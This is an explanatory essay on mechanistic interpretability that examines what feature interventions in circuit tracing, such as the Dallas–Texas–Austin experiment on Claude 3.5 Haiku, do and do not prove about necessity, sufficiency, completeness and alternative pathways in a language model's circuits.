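# What a successful feature intervention does and does not prove about a circuit

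## What a feature intervention is and which claims are drawn from it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain the computation inside neural networks in terms people can understand. Much of it concerns large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers propose circuits, which are sets of internal components and connections that they think produce a particular behaviour. To check a circuit, they usually perform an intervention, in which they change an internal value while the model runs and measure what happens. For example, if a proposed circuit uses a representation of Texas as an intermediate step in answering a question about Dallas, suppressing that representation should disrupt the answer. If it does, the result is good evidence for some parts of the circuit and little evidence about others, depending on how the method works, but people often treat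 it as proof of the whole circuit.

### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model's activations are the values that all these parts take on for a given text.

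Neurons are the obvious units for describing a circuit, but they are hard to use because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call such neurons polysemantic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They attribute this partly to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so there aren't enough neurons for each concept to have a separate one.

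Researchers try to get around this by using features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that a separately trained network (a "learned dictionary") picks out and that researchers treat as one variable. The dictionary typically has more features than the model has neurons, and it is trained so that almost all features are zero on any given token. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher reads passages on which it is strongly active and gives it a label, such as "Texas". The label is the researcher's interpretation of those examples, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels "very rough interpretations".

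The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis may be weaker than most of this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took neuron activations before the MLP's last projection, whereas earlier comparisons had taken them after it, and changed how they scored each neuron's importance. With these changes, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on a test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit about as small as one built from a learned dictionary. Features are still the usual unit in circuit tracing, but an intervention can target either features or neurons.

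### Transcoders and the replacement model

The best-known dictionaries, sparse autoencoders, reconstruct a model's activations. A transcoder instead approximates the output an MLP computes from its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction in the same terms. Transcoders are more useful for studying circuits because a circuit is a claim about steps of computation, and a transcoder can replace one of those steps.

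*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper that accompanies the Haiku study, uses a transcoder variant that spans layers. Each feature belongs to one layer, and the transcoder multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the feature's encoder weights. If the result passes a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. An active feature then adds its activation times a decoder vector to the predicted MLP output at its own layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

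Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder's features produces a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original made of more readable parts. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement model gave the same top next token as the original on half of a test set from which they had removed the easy cases.

That is too loose to explain one particular answer, so researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add that difference back in as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly, but "only on the given input", as *Latent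 Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because the error terms were computed from that input.

The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's outputs on one prompt, but it may compute them by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point. Agreement in mechanism is called mechanistic faithfulness, and the way the local replacement model is built does not guarantee it.

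### The attribution graph

The local replacement model is simple enough that a researcher can compute how much each part contributes to each later part. The result is an attribution graph, and it covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

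A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) the strength of the connection between the two in the local replacement model. To take invented numbers: if a "Dallas" feature has activation 5 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has strength 0.4, the edge carries 2. Add up all the edges into the "Texas" feature and the total is its input before the threshold.

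Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They influence the answer, but nobody can say where that influence came from or what it means. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. According to Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, the OpenMOSS group later tried to fill this gap by adding interpretable attention components to the method, and redrew the Dallas graph with them.

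Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes and treat each group as one node. In one of their examples, the model has to complete an acronym, and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this task, so the three become one supernode. People do this grouping by hand. The team tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed.

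### Inhibiting, activating and swapping

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model and has to be tested there. The test usually takes one of three forms. Inhibiting a feature means setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. This is a stronger change than ablation, which only removes the feature's contribution by replacing its value with zero, an average, or the value from another input. Activating a feature means giving it a high value on a prompt where it was weak or inactive. Swapping means inhibiting one group of features and activating another in its place.

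Since a feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to many layers, the researcher first picks a range of layers. She computes what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature at its new value, writes those outputs into the original model, and runs the model from the end of the range, with attention patterns still fixed. Then she measures how active the other features in the graph are and how the probabilities of the output tokens have changed. The procedure itself produces some of the agreement between graph and measurement, which is one reason Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on the output probabilities than on the other features.

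Researchers choose the strength of an intervention by trial and error. Ameisen and colleagues call their choices "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven" and report that setting features to zero often doesn't meaningfully change the output. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to be stronger to make up for the missing part.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

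The best-known example of the whole procedure starts from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. The model might reach the answer in two steps, as a person would, going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

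Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph and sorted its main features into six supernodes: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They fixed the labels and groupings before they measured any intervention. The labels required some judgement. The "capital" group includes a feature active on words for "capital" in several languages. The "Texas" group combines features that each stand for something narrower than the state. One feature in "say Austin" is active on landmarks in central Texas, and they included it because of the token it promotes.

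In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state", while "capital" activates "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then jointly raise the probability of Austin, partly through direct edges to the output and partly through "say Austin". Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas". The paper concludes that two-step reasoning takes place and "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning".

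They then inhibited five of the groups in turn, setting each to minus two times its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" features to zero but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model's top answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting "capital" nearly eliminated the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left "Texas" largely intact, and the most likely next word became "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" also led to completions that were not capitals. When they inhibited "Texas", "say Austin" dropped to about a fifth of its normal activity and the probability of Austin fell below 10%. When they inhibited "state", the model still answered Austin, at 91%, even though "state" is in the graph.

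The swap is the more striking result. If the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To find features for California, the team ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered Sacramento. They repeated this with four other places, with "Texas" set to −2× each time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the following results.

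| City in the related prompt | Features activated | Strength | Top answer on the Dallas prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland | California | +2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | +2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | +8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three places that are not US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places' features may fit less naturally into the mechanism at work on the original prompt. That seems plausible, but it also makes those three rows weaker evidence than the first two about what the model does without intervention.

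Other groups have since found a similar structure in other models. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode report that the small model Gemma-2-2B also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features on a similar prompt, again with shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues repeated the case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using plain neurons. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand based on their descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the top answer. The similar results across two models and two kinds of unit are reassuring, but choosing 23 of 257 neurons by hand with the earlier result in mind leaves some room for finding the expected groups. The Haiku example was also selected, from a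 method that gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Five claims

Someone who has just watched Austin turn into Sacramento might come away believing any of the following.

1. The Texas features are necessary: without them, the model fails to answer "Austin" on this prompt.
2. They are sufficient: supplying their values produces the answer that goes with Texas, at least in prompts of this kind.
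3. They mean "Texas", and the label does not cover for something narrower, broader or merely associated with the state.
4. The circuit is complete, so that the six groups and their connections leave out nothing that matters to the answer.
5. No other account fits, which is to say that no different circuit or interpretation explains the same results equally well.

A single result bears on each of these claims to a different degree. Inhibiting the "Texas" features bears most directly on necessity, although pushing them to minus two times their original value does more than remove them. The swap is closer to a test of sufficiency, but only for the California features and in a prompt that still contains the words "capital" and "state". It also lends the labels some support, since the model named the capital of the place whose features the researchers had written in. The experiment offers little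 evidence of completeness, and the shortcut edge already counts against treating the two-step path as the whole mechanism. It offers the least support for uniqueness, because that would require naming a rival account and finding an intervention on which the two accounts predict different answers.

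## Reading what the experiment measured

Before asking what an intervention shows about a circuit, a researcher should write down what she did. "We suppressed the Texas features and the model stopped answering Austin" could describe many experiments with different results. A full description names the component, where she changed its value, the new value, whatever she held fixed, the prompts, the run she compared against and the quantity she measured. For the Texas inhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the description looks roughly like this.

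| Entry | Inhibiting "Texas" on the Dallas prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Component | All features in the "Texas" supernode at once |
| Place | The positions where the graph has those features, over a chosen range of layers |
| New value | −2 times each feature's original activation |
| Held fixed | Attention patterns, and the MLP outputs inside the range once the edit is in them |
| Prompts | One |
| Comparison | The same prompt with no edit |
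| Outcomes | Probability of "Austin"; activity of the other supernodes |

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives a good example of such a description. It extends circuit tracing from language models to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over several steps. An intervention in the paper multiplies a feature's activation by a factor α at every position and, unless stated otherwise, at every step. The transcoder computes the output of the MLP that contains the feature, the rest of the model runs unchanged, and the outcome is the finished image. Deciding whether an image has changed as predicted takes judgement, so in ten of the experiments people labelled pairs of images without knowing which one came from the edited run, using labels the team had fixed beforehand.

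### The effect as a difference

Let m(x) be the outcome on prompt x, for example the probability of "Austin". The expression do(c = v) means that the researcher sets component c to the value v while the model runs. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to separate setting a variable from merely observing that it has some value. The intervention effect is then

effect = average of m(x) under do(c = v) − average of m(x) without the edit,

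with both averages taken over the same prompts. The Dallas experiment has only one prompt, so there is nothing to average. The probability of "Austin" went from 98% to below 10%, an effect of more than 88 percentage points. That number belongs to the value −2×. Setting the features to zero would give another number, and the choice of a value that fairly represents "removed" is a problem of its own in tests of necessity.

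The apparent effect of an edit also depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose only two answers are possible, and an edit lowers the logit margin (the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other one) by 4. On a prompt where the margin was 8, the probability of the right answer falls from 99.97% to 98.2%, so the edit appears to do almost nothing. On a prompt where the margin was 2, the probability falls from 88% to 12%. A researcher who reports only probabilities might conclude that the component matters on the second prompt and not on the first, although the edit lowered the margin by the same amount on both.

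Averages can also be misleading. An edit that raises the probability by 40 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 40 points on the other half has an average effect of zero, so the effect on each prompt is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Keeping the reconstruction error in place

To edit a feature, the researcher has to go through the learned dictionary, which reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. Let h be the activation at some point in the model, z the list of feature activations, D the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and b a constant. The dictionary's reconstruction of h is b + Dz. The error is whatever the reconstruction misses:

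e = h − (b + Dz).

Now the researcher changes z to z′. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

Only the contribution of the edited features differs between h and h′. A simpler method is to write the new reconstruction, b + Dz′, straight into the model. But this equals h + D(z′ − z) − e, so the researcher has not only edited the features but also deleted e, everything the dictionary failed to capture at that point.

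Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simpler method lowers the logit margin for "Austin" by 2.0, and that deleting the error without changing any feature lowers it by 1.5. The feature edit may then account for only about 0.5 of the drop, though its share could be larger or smaller because the later layers are nonlinear and the two changes can interact. Most of the 2.0 would reflect the dictionary's reconstruction error, so attributing all of it to the feature would overstate the feature's effect.

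The same reasoning applies to transcoders, with the MLP's output in place of h. The error is not negligible even with Haiku's largest transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues replace a feature's original contribution to the reconstruction with its modified one, which should leave the error unchanged. In the image experiments of Mazur and colleagues, the transcoder supplies the whole MLP output, so the image could change even at α = 1, where the feature keeps its original value. A clean comparison therefore needs a baseline image that is also produced with the transcoder.

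Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even with the error kept, the edited activation may be one that the model never produces on ordinary text.

### What the controls rule out

The easiest control is the null edit, in which the researcher runs the whole procedure with z′ = z. If she has preserved the error, h′ equals h and the output should stay the same. If the output changes, something in the procedure other than the feature is affecting it, such as a dropped error term or a mistake in the code. An unchanged output therefore rules out the procedure itself as the cause of the effect.

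Any sufficiently large change to the model's activations might have removed "Austin", even one unrelated to Texas. To test this, the researcher needs a matched-magnitude control. She measures the length of the change she made, D(z′ − z), and instead adds a vector of the same length in a different direction. If "Austin" still disappears, the original result provides little evidence about the role of Texas. This control matters most for inhibition experiments, because a disrupted model will often lose the right answer. Swap experiments are less vulnerable, since it is hard to see how a random disturbance would produce "Sacramento" at 97%.

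But a random direction may be too weak a control. Ameisen and colleagues note that random directions may fall into dimensions where the model is relatively inactive. An arbitrary vector could then have no effect even if nearly any feature from the dictionary would have a large one. The random-feature control addresses this problem by applying the same kind of edit to other features from the same dictionary. If editing the Texas features has a much larger effect, the researcher can rule out that the answer is just sensitive to edits along dictionary directions in general.

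A feature drawn at random from millions is almost certainly inactive on the prompt. Inhibition multiplies a feature's activation, so applying −2× to an inactive feature changes nothing, and this control makes the target feature look specific. The researcher should instead draw from features that are active on the prompt, preferably at similar layers and positions, and match the size of the change in activation as well as the multiplier. The Dallas experiment has something close to such a comparison, in which inhibiting the "state" group at the same −2× left "Austin" at 91%. This shows that inhibiting an active group at that multiplier does not always disrupt the answer, but the same multiplier need not produce the same size of change.

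Random features are also a weak baseline because they are unrelated to the task. A harder comparison uses features that a researcher might have picked without a circuit. Mazur and colleagues made this comparison when they tried to correct a colour prior, the generator's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Editing features chosen from the attribution graph destroyed the object less often than editing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target feature. It also fixed the colour more often than editing the target alone. This is evidence that the graph contributed something that co-activation did not, but it concerns control of the image and does not show whether the model normally uses the route in the graph.

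### Agreement that the method guarantees

Even with good controls, an intervention can appear to confirm more of the graph than it tested. This can happen because Ameisen and colleagues write an edit into a range of layers using a procedure they call constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs in that range at the values computed at the start. Only the layers after the range can respond to the change. If they instead added the feature's contribution at every layer during the run, they could count its effect twice, because what the feature writes at one layer may already cause part of what it writes at the next.

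In the earlier invented example, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" contributes 2, the product of an activation of 5 and a connection strength of 0.4. Inhibiting "Dallas" to −2× changes its activation to −10 and the contribution to −4, so the input to the "Texas" feature falls by 6. The graph predicts this drop by multiplying the change in activation, −15, by the connection strength. The experiment does the same multiplication, because it writes the same feature directions into the model, with the same attention patterns, and reads the result with the same encoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and that agreement is guaranteed when the patched range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

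Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. Inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically, so only the changes in C and the token test anything. Whether these occur as predicted depends on the original model's MLPs, which could have been unaffected by the change in B or offset it. Ameisen and colleagues call these later changes knock-on effects and treat them as the real test.

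In the Dallas experiment, the drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is weak evidence. The drop in "say Austin" is stronger evidence, but part of it may also be automatic, because the graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The output probabilities are the strongest evidence, because they depend on all the layers that the researcher left free and are what the circuit is supposed to explain. But where a feature has a direct edge to the output, some of its effect there is automatic too.

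Constrained patching can also hide real effects. In the acronym example, where the model must complete "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. If the patched range extends past those layers, the fixed MLP outputs overwrite the response the researcher wants to measure. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range grew longer. A small effect may mean only that the range ended too late, and readers can't judge whether it did unless the report states the range.

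Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range and so captures knock-on effects there. But it has to encode and decode the features repeatedly, so errors build up and the edit becomes less precise. They consider it less suitable for checking edges.

### How well the graph predicts interventions in general

Case studies cannot show how often the method works, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran systematic checks. In one, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph, counting indirect paths as well as direct edges. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph tended to have larger effects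 in the model.

That is a respectable result, but it is weaker evidence for the circuit than it looks. Because the measure of influence has no sign, they used the absolute size of each effect, so the check doesn't test whether the graph was right about which features excite and which inhibit. A ranking can also be right when the predicted sizes are wrong. Because they used constrained patching over a short range starting at the feature's own layer, the correlation also includes direct effects that were bound to agree with the graph.

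A related check on 20 prompts avoids some of this by ablating each feature and measuring how far the model's next-token distribution moves. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of that change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. So the indirect paths in the graph carry information about which features matter to the answer.

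The most demanding check compared the whole local replacement model with the original, an 18-layer research model. The team made the same small change in both, then subtracted the unperturbed activations to measure each model's response. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means that the responses point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. At 0.8, about 64% of the squared length of the original model's response lies along the predicted direction. The detailed results for the team's largest dictionary are a little lower in places, with cosines of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

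The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, while its predicted size can be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed while the original recomputes them. The graph therefore predicts effects reasonably well a few layers after an edit, but much less well many layers after it. This is a problem because the interesting claims are about these later effects, and the automatic agreement covers only direct ones. The figures also come from a small model whose best transcoder had about half the reconstruction error of the one for Haiku, so they may not apply to Haiku.

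The case studies succeed so regularly, even though the replacement model drifts this much, partly because their tests are less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as "very coarse". They usually edit several features at once, check whether other groups of features and the output move in the expected direction, and use the layer range with the largest effect. Choosing the range this way calls for a correction when someone judges how strong the evidence is.

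Their experiment on the sum 36 + 59 shows the difference between predicting which part of an answer will change and predicting the new answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Only the last digit changed in both cases, which supports the claim that one pathway handles the last digit and another the approximate size. A more specific explanation, that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, fits the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The authors warn against reading much into the first match.

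### Pearl's levels and the question of necessity

Even a well-measured effect can support a weaker claim than the one a researcher wants to make. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, distinguish such claims using Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association questions are about whether A and B occur together. Intervention questions are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about whether, given what happened in a particular case, B would have been different if A had been. Evidence from one level does not by itself settle a question at a higher one.

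Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations, that shows an association, but not that the model uses the information. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention effect on the tested prompts. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

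Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half used wording, typically "encodes" or "*the* circuit", that readers could take to mean more than the method supported. Language models annotated the claims under human oversight, and the strength of each claim was inferred largely from its verbs. The study is better evidence of loose writing in the field than of false findings, and Joshi and colleagues refer only to potential gaps.

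Their position on necessity is more contentious. They say a patching experiment shows that an edit shifts the output on average, and they call the component "sufficient" for that shift. This is a weaker sense of the word than one in which supplying a value produces the whole behaviour. They argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim that the output for a specific input would have been different without the component. Intervention evidence therefore does not settle whether the component is necessary.

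Counterfactuals are easier to test in a language model than in a patient. Doctors can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it in the same circumstances, so they never see the second outcome. Pearl's method for counterfactuals deals with this in three steps: infer the unobserved background factors from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held at their inferred values. With a language model, the first step is trivial because the researcher has the weights and the prompt, which determine the output probabilities apart from small numerical differences between runs. She can run the Dallas prompt, run it again with the Texas features set to zero, and compare the results. Random sampling affects which token the model prints, but she can compare probabilities or fix the random seed.

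Joshi and colleagues define necessity by this comparison, between the output on a given input with the component set to zero and the output on the same input with no edit. The objection therefore seems right within a limited scope. For a tested prompt and a stated replacement value, researchers can answer the counterfactual question directly by intervening. An average effect is computed from these single-prompt comparisons, so anyone who has computed the average already has the evidence and only needs to report it. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this, since their open questions include when patching coincides with a true counterfactual in transformers.

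Their argument still applies to claims that go beyond the tested run. "Without the component" is ambiguous until the researcher says what replaces the component and what stays fixed. For example, freezing the attention patterns may give a different answer from letting them respond. Rerunning the model shows what happens when the feature's activation changes, but the claim "if the model had not represented Texas, it would not have said Austin" also requires that the feature is the model's representation of Texas. Reruns on the Dallas prompt, however many, cannot show what the model does on other prompts or rule out other pathways that could explain the same results.

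### Grading the evidence

In their survey of sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim separately, so one experiment can be strong evidence that a feature is useful for controlling the model but weak evidence about the feature's normal role. They assign the grades by judgement, without numerical thresholds. Their criteria, which apply equally well to transcoder features, are condensed below.

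| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The description of the feature is right | A label based only on selected examples that activate the feature | The description predicts activation on new examples, both positive and negative | It also survives difficult negatives and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Predictions generalise and are well calibrated; baselines had equal supervision; checks for confounding and data leakage |
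| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Features active together, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect on behaviour | Counterfactuals that change the meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways or of dependencies within the circuit |
| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Baselines with matched feature selection and control, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

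On this scale, inhibiting the Texas features gives moderate evidence that they play a role in the mechanism. The swap to California is closer to strong evidence, because it changes the meaning of the intermediate step and lets us predict a specific new answer. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is an alternative pathway that would need its own test.

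## Testing whether the component is necessary

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. But a running model can't simply leave a component out, because later layers need some value in its place. A claim of necessity is therefore relative to a behaviour, a set of prompts and a replacement value. Let m(x) be the logit margin on prompt x, so that the model prefers the right answer when m(x) is above zero. Component c is necessary on a set of prompts, relative to the value v, if for every x in the set

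m(x) > 0 without the edit, and m(x) ≤ 0 under do(c = v).

Few components pass this test on every prompt, so it is usually better to report how often the behaviour fails and how far the margin drops.

### What takes the component's place

Zero ablation tests what happens when the component contributes nothing. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over many texts, to test whether the behaviour needs the information specific to this prompt. Resample ablation, a form of patching, instead uses the component's value on another input.

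These questions can have different answers. Suppose that an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) has an output of 10 on the tested prompt and averages 8 on similar prompts. Each unit of output adds 0.5 logits to the margin, which is 3 logits. Zero ablation lowers the margin by 5 logits, to −2, so the answer fails. Mean ablation lowers it by 1, to 2, so the answer survives. Both results are correct, because the model needs the head's usual output but not the extra output on this prompt. In practice, some neurons involved in questions about capitals matter only under zero ablation.

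Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the unit's default value. Transcoder features meet that condition because they are zero on almost every token. Their average over ordinary text is therefore close to zero, which makes mean ablation nearly the same as zero ablation. The two differ if the researcher averages over prompts from the same task. Setting a "Texas" feature to its mean over twenty questions about Texan cities would leave most of its activation in place.

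An average can also be a value that never occurs. If the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which is never an actual value. Resampling avoids this, at least for the component taken by itself, and it lets researchers test more specific questions. To study subject–verb agreement, for example, a researcher can run "The manager" with a value taken from "The managers" and see whether the model's prediction changes from "is" to "are". But the new value also brings in its own information. Writing the Oakland value into the Dallas prompt removes Texas and may also add California, so a fall in "Austin" could come from either change. Drawing values from several unrelated prompts and averaging the effects reduces this problem.

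### Why inhibition is not removal

Circuit tracing mostly uses inhibition, which pushes a feature past zero and writes the opposite of its direction into the model. Suppose that a feature contributes g to a margin of M and that its effect is proportional to its activation. Multiplying the activation by k then leaves a margin of

M − (1 − k)g.

Suppose the margin is M = 3 and the feature contributes g = 1.2 of it. Setting the feature to zero leaves a margin of 1.8, so the behaviour survives. Multiplying the feature by −1 leaves 0.6, and multiplying it by −2 leaves −0.6, which changes the answer. The −2× edit subtracts three times the feature's contribution, so any feature that supplies more than a third of the margin will look necessary.

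In the Dallas experiment, the −2× edit took "Austin" from 98% to below 10%, which is a fall in log-odds (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p)) from 3.9 to below −2.2. Setting the features to zero would change their activation by a third as much. If log-odds fell in proportion to that change, "Austin" could still have a probability of about 87%. Under the same assumption, setting the features to zero would bring "Austin" below 50% only if the −2× edit brought it below about 0.04%. The model is not linear, so these figures don't predict what zero ablation would do, but they show that the inhibition result leaves open whether the model needs those features to answer "Austin".

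There is still a reasonable argument for inhibition if Ameisen and colleagues are right that their edits capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose the model represents Texas with a total strength of 3, of which the dictionary's features account for 1. Setting those features to zero leaves 2, while setting them to −2 times their original value cancels the remainder, so inhibition comes closer than ablation to removing the representation. But the researcher doesn't know what fraction the features capture. If they captured all of it, the same edit would push Texas to −6. Even if the edit cancelled the representation exactly, the result would show that the model needs its representation of Texas, but not that it needs these particular features.

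In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, one result depends on the strength of the intervention. Inhibiting the group "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer's logit at −1×, but a visible one at −5×. They attribute this partly to the group's size (one feature, compared with six in "say D_") and partly to its indirect route to the output. By the formula above, −5× subtracts six times the group's contribution. The effect at that strength is evidence that "say _A" pushes towards the answer, but not that the group is necessary for it. A researcher who wants to claim necessity should plot the margin against k and report its value at k = 0.

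### When another component can do the same job

Even a clean removal can hide a feature's contribution if another feature can take its place. Suppose that features A and B both feed a later component, which adds 3 logits to the margin between two answers when either or both are present. Without them, the margin is zero and the model favours neither answer. Removing either feature alone leaves the margin at 3, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time will find that neither has any effect, although together they account for the whole margin.

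Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example Mueller borrows from the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw by itself, yet it seems absurd to say that neither broke the bottle.

Suppose instead that B stays off while A is active and switches on only when A is removed. The output measurements are the same as before, with a margin of 3 unless the researcher removes both features. But of the two, only A now contributes to the margin in the ordinary run, and A still gets a score of zero from the ablation. B doesn't appear in the attribution graph, because the graph shows only active features. The researcher has to remove A and look for features that become active to find B.

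The causation literature calls this preemption. Mueller writes that single ablations would discover A in such a case and miss only B. That seems right only if B restores less than the full effect, or if the researcher measures something between A and the output. If B is a perfect backup, ablating either component alone leaves the output unchanged.

### Evidence that models compensate

An early study of language-model circuits found backup of this kind. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the team knocked those heads out, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, took over. They suspected dropout was the cause, because this training technique switches off random parts of the network and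 so encourages spare capacity.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its value from 15 other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. They also computed each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that logit if no other layer responds. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it should lower it by at least that much, since it also deprives later layers of their input.

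Later layers made up much of the difference. In the examples shown, removing one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was a middle one, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that supplies 3 logits would make it appear to supply only 0.9.

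In the study, the direct effect of the removed layer also explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. Nearly all of that response came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, so the name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads, describes only part of what McGrath and colleagues measured. They also worked with whole layers on one kind of task, and left open whether individual features have backups.

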